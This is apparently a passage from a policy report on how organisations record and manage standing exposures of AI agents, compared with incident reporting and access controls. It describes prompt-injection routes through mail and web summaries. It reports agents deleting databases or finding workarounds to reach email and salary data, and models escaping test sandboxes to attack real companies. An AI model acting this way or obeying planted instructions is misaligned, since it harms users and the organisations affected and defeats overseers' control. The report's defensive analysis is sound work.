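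The scheme covers both what the designers intended and what happened. A report would state how much autonomy the design allowed the agent and how much it had during the incident. In one example, an agent writes code that makes private data public, but a person approves the code before it goes live. At the other extreme, a user lets an agent run its own insecure code without review. The report would also list the tools available to the agent and those it used, with the exact requests and responses. The two lists can differ widely. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this gap to the one on Android phones, where apps often request more permissions than they use.

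Delegation needs its own entry because an agent may receive a task from a person or another agent, and may act under a user's account or its own. If a finance agent pays a false invoice, investigators need to know who or what started the task and whose permissions the agent used. The fault might lie with the original request, an agent that passed it on, or an account with too many permissions.

A report with all this detail could describe much of a dangerous configuration. But Pustozerova and colleagues use "effective" for what an agent did during an incident, whereas effective authority includes everything it could have done. Suppose the email assistant's report lists file search as an available tool and shows that the assistant used it to find one tax return. Neither entry indicates that the same search could open the whole company's salary records. An investigator could work this out from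 the account and credentials, which the scheme also covers, but only by looking beyond the theft.

Pustozerova and colleagues also argue that a vulnerability can belong to an entire system even though "no single model is vulnerable". For example, one agent might summarise web pages while another uses the summaries to update a company's price list. If a page contains a false instruction to halve every price, the first agent could include it in an accurate summary and the second could obey it, because its job is to act on the summaries. Both would have done what their designers intended. A report that named only one of the models would misdirect investigators, so the scheme includes the planned and actual arrangement of agents, the messages between them and their communication protocols.

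Such a report would be expensive to produce, and it could still miss an attack. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent might alter its own logs, and that attackers who know the reporting scheme could design attacks that it would not record. Nobody yet knows how much of the activity before and after an event companies need to log.

### What current reports contain

Public records fall far short of these proposals. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a field for the agent's tool access, but it is "unknown" in all 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources do not establish whether any safeguard worked. The registry draws on public material, and the companies involved may know much more. These gaps show that an outsider can rarely reconstruct a configuration from what a company publishes after an event, which strengthens the case for fuller reports. They also mean that including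 the configuration in the incident report is largely untried.

Sidhu and colleagues offer a template that could narrow the gap. They reviewed how governments, databases and researchers define, monitor, report and analyse AI incidents, and found little consistency. For example, the European Commission's draft form concentrates on identifying the product, while the OECD's framework gives more weight to how and where people used it. Sidhu and colleagues' template has space for the system's level of autonomy and its connections to outside tools, although this part appears to be optional. They also recommend that organisations keep a time-stamped log of configuration changes, including changes in tool access and deployment approvals.

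That log could establish when an exposure began, which the template's dates could not do. The template defines the start date as when the incident first occurred and the end date as when the system returned to normal functioning. For the email assistant, the start date would be in July, when the tax return got out, and March would not be recorded. The end date would be hard to fill in, since the assistant had functioned normally throughout.

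### Issues and variants

The AI Incident Database's editors have been trying to include standing risks since 2022. In the database's first two years, they admitted only events in which AI had allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, and reports of other dangers accumulated in the review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second category, the "issue", for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected".

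One example from the editors' queue is a set of at least nine reports about facial-recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors had not accepted these as incidents because they knew of no Palestinian whom the systems had misidentified. They could have counted the systems' existence as a harm to privacy and equal treatment. But human guards might impose the same harms without the technology, so the case might not meet the requirement that the harm would not have occurred without AI. The editors could add the case to the database as an issue without resolving that question.

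Once the systems began to make mistakes, a separate entry for every misidentified person would soon overwhelm the editors. McGregor and colleagues proposed recording the first case as an incident and later ones as its "variants", which share the same causes, produce similar harms and involve the same AI systems. Each variant would have its own number, attached to the original incident's, so people could still cite it individually.

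The distinction between incidents and issues draws on CVE, the reference system for software flaws. McGregor and colleagues compare an issue to a known flaw in web-server software, and an incident to a server that reveals private data. Server owners should be able to fix the flaw without waiting for a leak, and McGregor and colleagues wanted AI issues to serve as the same kind of warning. They call the leak an "exposure", so in their usage an exposure is an event rather than a lasting state.

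Issues that concern a particular deployed system, as at the checkpoints, come close to standing exposures, but others are much more general. A blog post by McGregor and colleagues about the new categories gives as examples an AI "prosecutor" developed in China and research showing that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software. An organisation could not assign either to an administrator and test whether it had gone away. The definition of an issue also does not include an owner or a condition for closing it.

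Variants resemble the manifestations of a single exposure, but variants have to produce similar harms. If the same settings let a coding agent delete a database in one session and publish a password in another, the second event would not be a variant of the first, and the editors would probably record two unrelated incidents. Variants therefore work well for a system that repeats one mistake, but less well for an agent whose configuration permits many different mistakes.

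It is hard to tell how much the editors use either category, because there appear to be no published figures. When McGregor and colleagues announced them in December 2022, issues were already searchable, but variants were still a plan. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) wrote that issues are often "incidents waiting to happen" and still referred to variants as a proposal. They also intended to align issues with the OECD's hazards, a term they expected to prevail. In 2026 the database's editorial guide still defines both categories.

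The database's regular reviews are still organised mainly around incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 109 incidents the database added between February and April. Seven were failures of agents or automated workflows, including the deletion of PocketOS's database. In another of the seven, an agent reportedly deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photographs while organising a desktop. Both exposures became public after the damage was done.

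### Hazards in the news

The OECD's monitor covers hazards as well as incidents, but it does not avoid this problem, because it finds both in news stories. A language model first classifies a summary of each story, and then every article about it. If most of the articles fall into a different category, the story moves there. For instance, a story first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only potential harm. The monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related stories a day. Its methodology page gives the resulting number of incidents and hazards as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

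The process suits events better than lasting dangers. It adds articles to a story for only four days, and later coverage is likely to be recorded as a separate event. A hazard that lasted six months could therefore appear as several unconnected entries, none showing how long it lasted. The OECD is also developing a way for people to submit cases directly, which could bring in hazards that journalists have not covered, if somebody outside the organisation knows about them.

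News coverage is also a poor guide to whether a danger has passed. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage is growing for some, declining for others and intermittent for the rest. A theme's share might decline because companies have fixed the problem, or because journalists have become more interested in something else.

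### The case for reporting near misses

Near-miss reports would give overseers an earlier warning. In the email assistant's case, the misaddressed message in May was a failed attempt that showed the whole route by which a stranger could steal a file. If the owner had been required to report and investigate it, the July theft might never have happened, and nobody would have had to imagine the attack in advance.

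Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They cite a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in which Dixon and Frase argue for mandatory reporting of all AI incidents, however minor, and of near misses. Another argument for a low reporting threshold is that harms too small to matter individually can add up to a serious one.

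Mandatory reports alone would miss events that a company fails to notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from the public, and adding a safety board to investigate incidents. An employee who saw the assistant's rejected message could then report it even if the company's monitoring had missed it. People may still keep quiet if a report could expose them to blame or legal liability.

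The main objection to a low threshold is the extra work it creates. Sidhu and colleagues note that wider reporting burdens both the companies and the authorities that receive the reports, especially if staff have to read each one. Agents work quickly and in large numbers, so a single company could generate many near misses a day. The company could group repeated cases, much as the AI Incident Database proposed to do with variants, but someone would still have to decide which cases belonged together.

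Kumar and colleagues' registry shows that workable attacks can be recorded before they hurt anyone. Of its 487 records, 285 are research demonstrations or weaknesses that researchers disclosed to the companies concerned, and only five of those involved real harm. But researchers mostly choose to study widely used products, and they are unlikely to examine the credentials on one company's laptops.

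### Exposures without a reportable event

Even under the widest of these proposals, the email assistant would go unrecorded from March until May because no reportable event had occurred, although the danger was the same as in July. Legal duties to report usually begin later still. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents depends on harm, so it does not cover a compromised agent that has not yet caused any.

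The coding agents that deleted temporary tables in a live database are a harder case, because something did happen, though it was neither an incident nor a near miss. An organisation could lower the reporting threshold again and require a report whenever an agent takes a consequential action that no person has checked. That rule would cover the deletions, but it would also cover a great deal of ordinary work and produce many reports describing the same settings, which would take more effort than recording the settings once.

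Supporters of incident reporting reasonably reply that one organisation's incident can be a warning to all the others. After PocketOS lost its database, any company could check whether its own agents could find a token with too much authority. Companies would learn what to look for far more precisely from a well-investigated report than from a general warning about agents. But a company that finds such a token has a danger to deal with and no incident of its own. It has to record the problem somewhere, assign someone to fix it and check that the fix worked.

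In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Turri (2026) suggested recording AI systems in a database before incidents occur and linking government registries of AI systems to incident reports. Overseers could then follow a system throughout its life and might notice early signs of trouble. The registries Turri describes list a system's purpose, inputs and outputs, techniques and responsible parties. To reveal a standing exposure, they would also need to list each deployment's credentials, approval settings and network access.

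## The case for using existing inventories and access controls

Organisations managed dangerous settings long before they had AI agents. They list their machines and software, agree on acceptable settings, and assign people to fix whatever falls short. The three developers whose agents could alter a live database had switched off a safeguard and used credentials that allowed too much access. On this view, both are familiar problems that a security team could handle by extending its existing procedures to agents. The remaining work would be to build better inventories and narrow the permissions, and a new kind of record would mostly duplicate old ones.

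### Configuration management

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on managing settings for security well before the current generation of agents. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011) describes a system's configuration as its components, how each is set up and how they connect. That description is broad enough to include an agent's tools and credentials. NIST (2019) updated the text without significantly changing the advice.

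The process has four phases. In the planning phase, an organisation writes a policy, lists its components and usually appoints a board to approve changes. It then agrees on a baseline, a reviewed set of specifications that people can alter only through a formal procedure. In the third phase, specialists analyse the security effects of each proposed change before the board decides on it. In the monitoring phase, staff or automated tools compare the live system with the baseline and the inventory.

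If the developers' baseline had required their agents to ask before running commands, a developer who wanted to switch the requests off would have had to propose the change, and an analyst would have checked which other safeguards it affected. If the developer had switched them off without proposing the change, a scan could have found the departure from the baseline. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar case in which a new tool alters the browser settings on a few workstations and leaves them open to attack. They also note that some people make unauthorised changes because they believe the procedure doesn't apply to them.

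The guidance also covers some of what advocates of a separate exposure record want. Organisations keep their old baselines, partly to help investigate incidents, and these could help establish when an exposure began. A change request stays open until somebody confirms that the change was made without problems.

However, this monitoring detects departures from what the organisation approved, and an approved configuration can itself be dangerous. One team might approve coding agents that run commands without asking, while another approves production credentials for debugging. Both settings would match their baselines, so a scan would flag neither. An analyst reviewing the second request could catch the combination, but only if they knew about the first.

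### Plans of action and milestones

US government agencies already keep a standing record of weaknesses they have not yet fixed. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, calls for a "plan of action and milestones" that documents how an organisation will correct the weaknesses it finds. Organisations update the plan with findings from assessments, audits and continuous monitoring, so they can record a weakness before it causes an incident.

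The handbook of CMS, the agency that runs the US public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, shows how this works. Staff first look for the root cause of a weakness, then write a plan with dated steps, the resources it needs and a named person responsible for carrying it out. In one sample entry, a security scanner misses part of an agency system. The plan has five steps over five months, starting with a review of the inventory and ending with a scan that staff check against the updated inventory.

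CMS allows 15 days to deal with a critical weakness, 30 for a high one, 90 for a moderate one and 365 for a low one, counting from the day somebody identified it. When a team misses its date, the entry becomes "Delayed" and the team must justify a new estimate. A senior official can accept a risk in rare cases, but staff must review that decision at least once a year. For critical and high weaknesses, a risk adviser closes the entry instead of the system's own security officer. If testers found the weakness by trying to break in, which is called a penetration test, they close the entry after trying again.

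An agency could already enter the developers' exposure in such a plan, describing the weakness as "development agents can alter production databases without an independent check", naming an owner and requiring a test before closing the entry. Government rules for cloud services also cover more than software flaws. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response*, part of the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, requires providers to track and fix "vulnerabilities and related exposures" continuously. It becomes mandatory for certification on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027.

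### An inventory of what an agent may do

These procedures depend on an inventory that describes agents properly, and most inventories were designed for ordinary software. A software bill of materials, for example, lists a program's components so that a company can check whether it uses a faulty one. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, point out that such a list might show that an agent includes a browser library without showing whether the agent can send email without approval. They propose an additional file that describes the agent's authority.

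The file's ten groups of fields cover the agent's identity and owner; its model; its prompts; its tools and their permissions; its memory and data sources; the software that runs it, including any sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what it can reach); its autonomy and approval rules; its links to other agents; its logs; and the origin of the file. An organisation can mark a field as unknown, and it can record a digital fingerprint of a prompt without disclosing the text.

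A program uses the file to calculate a risk score from six inputs: the agent's autonomy, the risk level of its most powerful tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outside systems, the persistence of its memory, and weaknesses in its governance. Missing approvals, missing logs and overly broad credentials count as governance weaknesses. Another program compares two versions of the file and flags changes such as a new tool or a deleted approval step. A company could run the comparison before each release and hold back any version that gives the agent more authority.

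Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in this format. They then made up to three random changes to each file, 33 in all, and the comparison program found and correctly classified every one. This shows the program works on changes to the fields it compares. Dutta and Moharir did not test whether it could find an exposure that nobody had written down, and they do not claim to have.

They also used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, including leaks from memory, misuse of credentials and missing approvals. A category counted as visible if a format had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. For memory leaks, these include the type of memory, how long it lasts and who can access it. Their format made 100 per cent of the applicable categories visible, compared with 10.5 per cent for a software bill of materials and 20.9 per cent for a similar list for AI models. Dutta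 and Moharir chose the categories, decided which fields each one needed and designed a format with those fields, so a score at or near 100 per cent was almost guaranteed. The measure also doesn't test whether anyone fills in the fields correctly. The low scores for the older formats are more informative, because they show that those formats have few fields for permissions and approvals.

To check the risk score, Dutta and Moharir built a second scorer with different weights. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The scorers gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", to only six of the 13 agents. The main scorer rated just one agent "High", although seven combined considerable autonomy with powerful tools. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide which agents to review first, and say human reviewers should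 help set the thresholds. Since both scorers use the same descriptions, their agreement cannot show that either ranking reflects real danger.

The file records an agent's declared authority, which can be greater or less than its effective authority. A description of PocketOS's agent, for instance, would probably have left out the token the agent found in an unrelated file. If a database administrator gives an agent's account more power, the agent's file stays the same, so comparing versions would not reveal the change. The file might also list a deletion tool whose requests the server always rejects.

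A file based on an agent's instructions can be wrong too. Keycard's *Agent Baseline* discusses a security exercise in which the prompt wrongly ruled out internet access. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their format depends on accurate declarations and that incomplete files can hide risks. Reading the settings directly from the systems that enforce them can reduce this problem.

### Exposures found by querying settings

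In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten common misconfigurations in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents with little or no programming. It also supplied queries that a security team can run to find each one. The first two columns of the table below summarise the list, and the third lists other factors that would determine how dangerous each finding is.

| Misconfiguration | What the queries find | What else determines the danger |
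|---|---|---|
| Overly broad sharing | Agents open to the whole organisation or to several organisations | The data and actions the agent offers |
| No authentication | Agents that people can use without signing in | The data and actions the agent offers |
| Risky web requests | Requests that bypass approved connections, lack encryption or use unusual ports | The information sent and the service at the other end |
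| Possible leaks by email | Agents that email outside addresses or let the model fill in details of the message | Access to private data and exposure to strangers' text |
| Dormant parts | Unused agents, actions and connections | Whether they still work and what they can reach |
| Author's credentials | Agents and tools that act through their creator's account | The creator's permissions and who can use the agent |
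| Credentials in the agent's logic | Passwords or keys stored as readable text | What they unlock and who can read them |
| Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Any tool that uses this standard for linking agents to other software | What the tool can do and whether anyone reviews it |
| Missing instructions | Published agents that plan their own steps without any instructions | The tools available to the agent |
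| No active owner | Agents whose owner's account is disabled | What the agent can still do |

A few of the queries look for a combination of facts, such as agents that can send email and also let the model supply details of the message, or MCP tools that run with their creator's credentials. Most look for a single fact, such as the absence of a sign-in, but the danger of nearly every item depends on other facts too. An agent that anyone can use without signing in is harmless if it can only show the canteen menu. A readable password comes closest to being dangerous on its own, because anyone who sees it can copy it, but the damage still depends on what it gives access to.

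Microsoft illustrates the list of ten risks with a help desk agent. A member of the support team connects it to an internal database through an MCP tool, then decides that users don't need to sign in because the agent is only for colleagues. According to Microsoft, this simple agent has more than half of the risks. The query for agents without authentication detects it, which is enough to start an investigation, but if the result shows only the missing sign-in, it omits the database connection that makes the exposure serious.

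An analyst could find the full combination by comparing the results of several queries, or by writing one query for agents that have a database tool and require no sign-in. Such a query would improve the inventory without requiring a new kind of record. But it would work only where the relevant settings can be queried, and the creator's database permissions, for instance, might be in a separate system.

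Many of the remedies are also changes to settings. An administrator can block unauthenticated agents across the organisation, limit how widely people share agents, or quarantine an agent that nobody uses. Microsoft advises staff to ask an agent's owner whether its behaviour is intentional before changing anything. This checks the agent's mandate, but is difficult if the agent has no active owner. In separate deployment guidance, Microsoft rates listing an organisation's agents as low effort, since those built in Copilot Studio register automatically. It rates assigning owners as medium effort, because several teams have to coordinate.

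### Permissions that expire with the task

Narrower permissions could remove many exposures instead of adding them to a list. Familusi, Manning and colleagues, in *Six security outcomes for safely building, deploying and operating AI agents*, take this approach in Agent Baseline, a draft standard from the software companies Docker, Keycard and Snyk. Its 35 controls fall under six outcomes:

- Discover: find every agent, its components and what it can reach.
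- Constrain: limit which agents and components may run, and isolate them from everything they don't need.
- Authorize: tie each action to an identified agent, a purpose and a task.
- Observe: keep evidence that connects the original request to the agent's actions and their results.
- Validate: test the agent and check what it produces.
- Respond: stop an unsafe agent and cancel its access.

The "Authorize" controls affect standing exposures most directly. Normally, an account keeps its permissions between tasks, and nobody asks why an agent is using them. Familusi and colleagues would make the agent eligible for access without giving it permanent access. The agent would request permission for each significant action, and a separate system would decide whether the action suited the task.

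In their example, a developer asks a coding agent to update a faulty software component. A credential broker checks the developer, the agent, the code repository and the task, then issues a short-lived credential for the one branch of code the agent needs. If a malicious file contains instructions to upload the developer's private access key, the agent finds no key in its workspace, and the network blocks the upload. If the agent passes work to another agent, the second cannot receive more authority than the first. The developer doesn't have to approve every harmless command, so they are less tempted to switch the approvals off.

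The same arrangement would help the email assistant. A request to summarise the morning's mail would give the assistant permission to read messages but not to send any during that task. A stranger's instruction to forward a private file by email would then fail, although the owner would still need to block other ways the assistant could leak the file.

Limiting an agent's authority to its task has support beyond the companies that drafted Agent Baseline. OpenAI includes it among five principles for businesses that use agents. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, recommends a trusted registry of agents and permissions no broader than each role needs. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper by Booth and colleagues on agent identity and authorisation. Salomon and colleagues say that NIST's work in this area emphasises identification, authorisation, auditing and controls,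 and they present their own record as an addition to such mechanisms.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for deciding whether agents are ready for business use, also focuses on the moment before an action takes effect. For example, a finance agent might prepare a $75,000 payment, but the system would not send it without the required approval. Such a check can stop a harmful payment even if nobody anticipated the combination of settings that made it possible.

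Temporary permissions do not remove every exposure. If debugging requires permission to alter a live database, the agent can still delete the wrong table during the task. If the broker grants that permission for every debugging task, the danger returns each time. The lasting fault is then in the broker's rules, and a reviewer who looks only for permanent credentials will miss it.

Introducing such a system also takes time, and some older software may not support it well. Snyk, one of the companies behind Agent Baseline, concedes that the 35 controls measure an organisation's coverage and are not a plan for improving it. Familusi and colleagues illustrate their approach with a worked example but report no trial of the approach. They also expect some agents to operate under exceptions to the rules and want the registry to give each exception an owner and an expiry date, so an approach that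 aims to remove exposures would still record some that remain.

### Who owns the combination

Salomon and colleagues accept that organisations need these tools alongside their proposed APV record, but they object that each tool covers only part of the problem. Monitoring software on a developer's machine records the commands, the access-management system holds the permissions, and a secret scanner finds the stored credentials. Database monitoring records the queries, and the agent platform holds the approval settings. None of these tools connects its part to the others and to the task the agent was supposed to perform.

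Existing procedures can divide responsibility in the same way. Johnson and colleagues assign each component to one system and one system owner. CMS requires staff to attach each weakness to an individual system or component, but also asks them to consider related systems and whether the problem is widespread. In the developers' case, the people in charge of the agent platform, the credentials and the database could each report that their part was in order. Dividing the exposure into three entries could also lead to three partial fixes, with nobody testing whether the agents could still alter the database.

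Supporters of inventories have a good answer to part of this problem. Familusi and colleagues want a map of everything each agent can reach, including through its components, and a control that detects dangerous combinations of access. Each agent also has a business owner and a technical owner. If those owners are accountable for whatever the agent can do, they are also responsible for what it can do with combined access. This answer is weaker when one exposure affects several agents with different owners, or when the fix has to be made in a database that none of those owners controls.

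Much of the remaining dispute is about names. Salomon and colleagues themselves cite NIST's configuration guidance as evidence that organisations already manage weaknesses that are not product defects. If an entry in an agency's plan of action described the whole combination, named one person to coordinate the fix and required a test on all three developers' machines, it would serve the same purpose as an APV record, whatever the agency called it. An organisation could also keep APV records in the database it already uses for its plans of action and avoid maintaining a second register.

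APV review differs in substance from existing controls in what it compares an agent with. Configuration monitoring compares the agent with an approved baseline, and a plan of action records missing or faulty controls. An APV reviewer asks whether the agent could cause effects beyond what its usual tasks authorise, which could reveal a problem in a configuration that passed both other checks. Agent Baseline's task-bound permissions involve a similar check, but the system makes it when the agent requests an action, whereas an APV reviewer would try to make it in advance.

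The two sides would also differ on what to fund first. If an organisation could quickly replace its agents' permanent credentials with temporary ones, it might have few exposures left to record, and a separate register would be hard to justify. If the replacement took a year, the organisation would have to track its exposures in the meantime. It could do this in its existing plan of action, provided that the plan accepted entries for combinations that cross several systems and gave each entry a single owner.

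## Do incident reports miss risks that arise from combined components?

An organisation can only track the exposures it knows about, and many organisations learn about them from incident reports. A standing exposure can stay out of those reports in three ways:

- No event has occurred. The email assistant could leak private files from March, but nobody had anything to report until May.
- An event occurred, but it was authorised or harmless. The coding agents that deleted temporary tables from a live database are an example.
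- A report blames one component. Suppose the investigators of July's theft conclude only that the model obeyed a stranger. The owner might switch to a newer model and give it the same access to private files, strangers' mail and outgoing messages.

It is easy to wrongly blame one component when an agent causes harm, because the consequences of a fault also depend on the rest of the system. In a March filing to NIST, Anthropic (2026) divides an agent system into four layers: the model, its tools, the harness (the software that runs the model in a loop and passes its requests to the tools) and the environment that limits what it can reach. A model that obeys a planted instruction may do little damage in a tightly isolated environment, but a great deal if it has broad access to files and a store of credentials. Anthropic observes that most security testing concentrates on the model, although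 the harness and the environment determine how far the damage can spread.

### Authorised agents and the definition of an incident

The usual American definition of a cybersecurity incident comes from a 2014 law on federal information security, and NIST uses it in its guide to incident response. The definition covers occurrences that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems "without lawful authority". Anthropic argues in its filing that this wording does not fit an agent that causes harm while acting within its permissions, when nobody has attacked or misused it.

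In one of Anthropic's three examples, a user asks an agent to delete the emails from the last month and from a particular person. The user means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. In another, an agent with no access to email finds that it can send a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In the third, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

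The salary example is the clearest case of a risk from combined components. The agent had permission to read every document it used, so no access control failed. An investigator who checked the documents one at a time would find nothing wrong. In the calendar example, an inventory would correctly record that the agent had no email tool, but the agent's effective authority exceeded this declared authority.

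The email example supports Anthropic's argument less well. Deleting messages that the user wanted to keep damages their availability, so the only obstacle to counting it as an incident is the phrase about lawful authority. NIST could remove that obstacle by judging an agent's authority by what the user authorised, which here was deleting only some of the emails, rather than by what the mail server allowed. Anthropic says only that such an agent is "arguably" acting with lawful authority.

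According to Anthropic, the seven example incidents in NIST's guide to incident response all begin with the words "an attacker". NIST's draft guidance on misuse leaves out accidental harm to public safety, and its guidance on secure development leaves out deployment. A draft of its 2024 guidance on generative AI listed misaligned goals as a risk, but the final version dropped the wording. Anthropic accepts that each choice was reasonable for its document, but together they leave no obvious place for harm by an uncompromised agent that is working normally.

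*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a Technology Policy Institute summary of more than 80 filings, reports that Microsoft also found the existing definitions unsuited to an authorised agent that causes harm. The Foundation for American Innovation raised a similar concern and asked for ways to detect an agent that departs from its authorised purpose even when it has valid credentials and legitimately granted permissions.

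These filings do not amount to support for a separate exposure record. Their most common position, which Wallsten and Oh Lam attribute to Microsoft among others, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a parallel one. NIST staff reached a similar conclusion in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which found wide agreement that established security practices remain relevant but need adapting for agents. Anthropic asked for a shared vocabulary to describe "what went wrong", which would help only after an incident had occurred.

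NIST has begun to consider new definitions. Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose two categories in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop in May. An "AI cybersecurity incident" is an attack on an AI system, and its working definition keeps the phrase "without lawful authority". An "AI-induced incident" is one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. NIST might limit that category to certain harms, such as harm to national security and public safety.

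The email assistant's failed message in May would probably fall under the first definition, which includes occurrences that "imminently" jeopardise a system and lists prompt injection as an example. The accidental deletion of a user's emails might fall under the second, if NIST does not limit the harms too narrowly. The deleted temporary tables would fall under neither, because nobody attacked the agents and no harm resulted. The assistant's first two months would also fall under neither, because there was no occurrence.

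### What a clean log can show

A long record without incidents can be evidence that a company's agents are safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the harmful event would happen and how many sessions the company has run.

Suppose an exposure leads to a harmful event once in every 100,000 sessions, on average, and a firm has run 20,000 sessions. The chance that any one session passes without harm is 99,999 in 100,000. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all of them do is that fraction multiplied by itself 20,000 times:

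(1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.82

The firm therefore has an 82 per cent chance of a clean log, even though the exposure was there in every session. Suppose fifty firms have the same exposure and each runs 20,000 sessions. Together they run a million sessions and should expect ten harmful events. About 41 of the firms will see none, though they are no safer than the other nine. Of those nine, about eight will see one event and one will see two or more.

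The same arithmetic shows why sharing incident reports is useful. The chance that none of the fifty firms sees an event is about 1 in 22,000, so at least one firm will almost certainly see one, though most will not. Those other firms get a warning only if the report reaches them. If firms publish only one event in ten, the expected number of public reports falls to one, with a 37 per cent chance of none.

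A firm does not know the true rate and has to estimate it from the log. Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three. If no events occur in *n* trials, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. This bound is the rate *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a value very close to 3/*n* for small rates.

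With 20,000 clean sessions, the firm can rule out rates above 3 in 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. That limit is 15 times the true rate in the example. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000, the firm would need 300,000 clean sessions. At 20,000 a year, that would take 15 years, and its agents would have changed many times by then.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and similar, and agent sessions often are not. The email assistant could process 20,000 messages from its owner's regular colleagues without revealing how it would respond to a hostile stranger. PocketOS's agent found its powerful token only after it ran into a credential problem, so sessions without such a problem would not have tested that danger. A new model, tool or credential can also change the rate, making earlier sessions a poor guide to later ones. Attackers who learn of a weakness will seek it out instead of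 arriving at random.

The calculation also assumes that the firm would notice every event. Automated monitors caught 61.7 per cent of the incidents in the cloud-service study that Sidhu and colleagues cite. If a firm relied only on monitors with that detection rate, its limit after 20,000 clean sessions would rise from about 1 in 6,700 to about 1 in 4,100. This is only an illustration, because cloud-service failures may be easier or harder to detect than harmful actions by agents. The study also counted only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, so the monitors' true detection rate could have been lower.

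### The incidents in Anthropic's security tests

The 2026 incidents in AI companies' security tests are the best-documented evidence on this question. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, the machines were online, contrary to the prompts, which also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic applies to its released products.

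Anthropic began its search because of a disclosure by OpenAI, not because of anything in its own logs. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic started reviewing its own tests on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July, it had identified three incidents involving six runs, four of which attacked the same company. On 27 July, it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

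The review was incomplete because the AI agents Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The runs included a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

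The six harmful runs in the first review don't give a reliable rate of harm, because Anthropic has not said how many of the 141,006 runs it examined had a working internet connection. That total counts the runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have obtained internet access. Dividing six by 141,006 gives a rate of about 1 in 23,500, but if only 1,000 runs had a working connection, the rate would be 1 in 167. The six were also far from independent, since four used the same model in the same exercise and attacked the same target, and the search had missed some relevant runs. The larger figure of 481 million is even less suitable as a denominator, because most of those transcripts came from other kinds of work.

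For similar reasons, a search that finds nothing may not be reassuring. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compares the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and argues that a clean review is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its transcripts are complete, its logs are intact and its search is sensitive enough. The organisation should also have someone independent check the result. Anthropic's first review did not meet the completeness condition, which came to light only because staff went back to the transcripts for another purpose.

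### Google's and OpenAI's incidents

Google's case closely resembles Anthropic's. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in May Google's Gemini model entered three real companies' systems during an exercise run by Irregular. The fictional target had the same name as a real company. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Irregular said the model was not supposed to have internet access.

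An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the same security issues had led to the incidents at other AI companies, but Raftari notes that Google has published no technical report and that the public record does not establish a common cause. If Irregular is right, one supplier's mistake exposed several companies that could not see each other's logs. Sabin also cites an unnamed source who said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Each side could therefore have followed the arrangement as it understood it and still left the connection open.

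OpenAI's incident was different because its models did not start with an open route to the internet. They had to break out of their isolated test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A simple check for an internet connection would have found nothing. Raftari attributes the risk to a combination of tools, shared credentials, reachable services and storage that persisted between runs, and concludes that no single capability explains the incident. Separate reviews might have judged each component acceptable.

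OpenAI also had warnings. According to Raftari's reconstruction, which is based on OpenAI's own report, staff noticed forbidden internet access in May, and monitoring software detected suspicious activity in late June. Responders dealt with the immediate problem, but the company resumed its tests before anyone had connected the signs. This resembles the loop that Salomon and colleagues describe, in which staff close each event but the conditions behind it remain. It is also evidence that event records can contain the information needed for a warning well before an incident. OpenAI lacked a record of any kind that brought the events together.

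### Different models with the same kind of exposure

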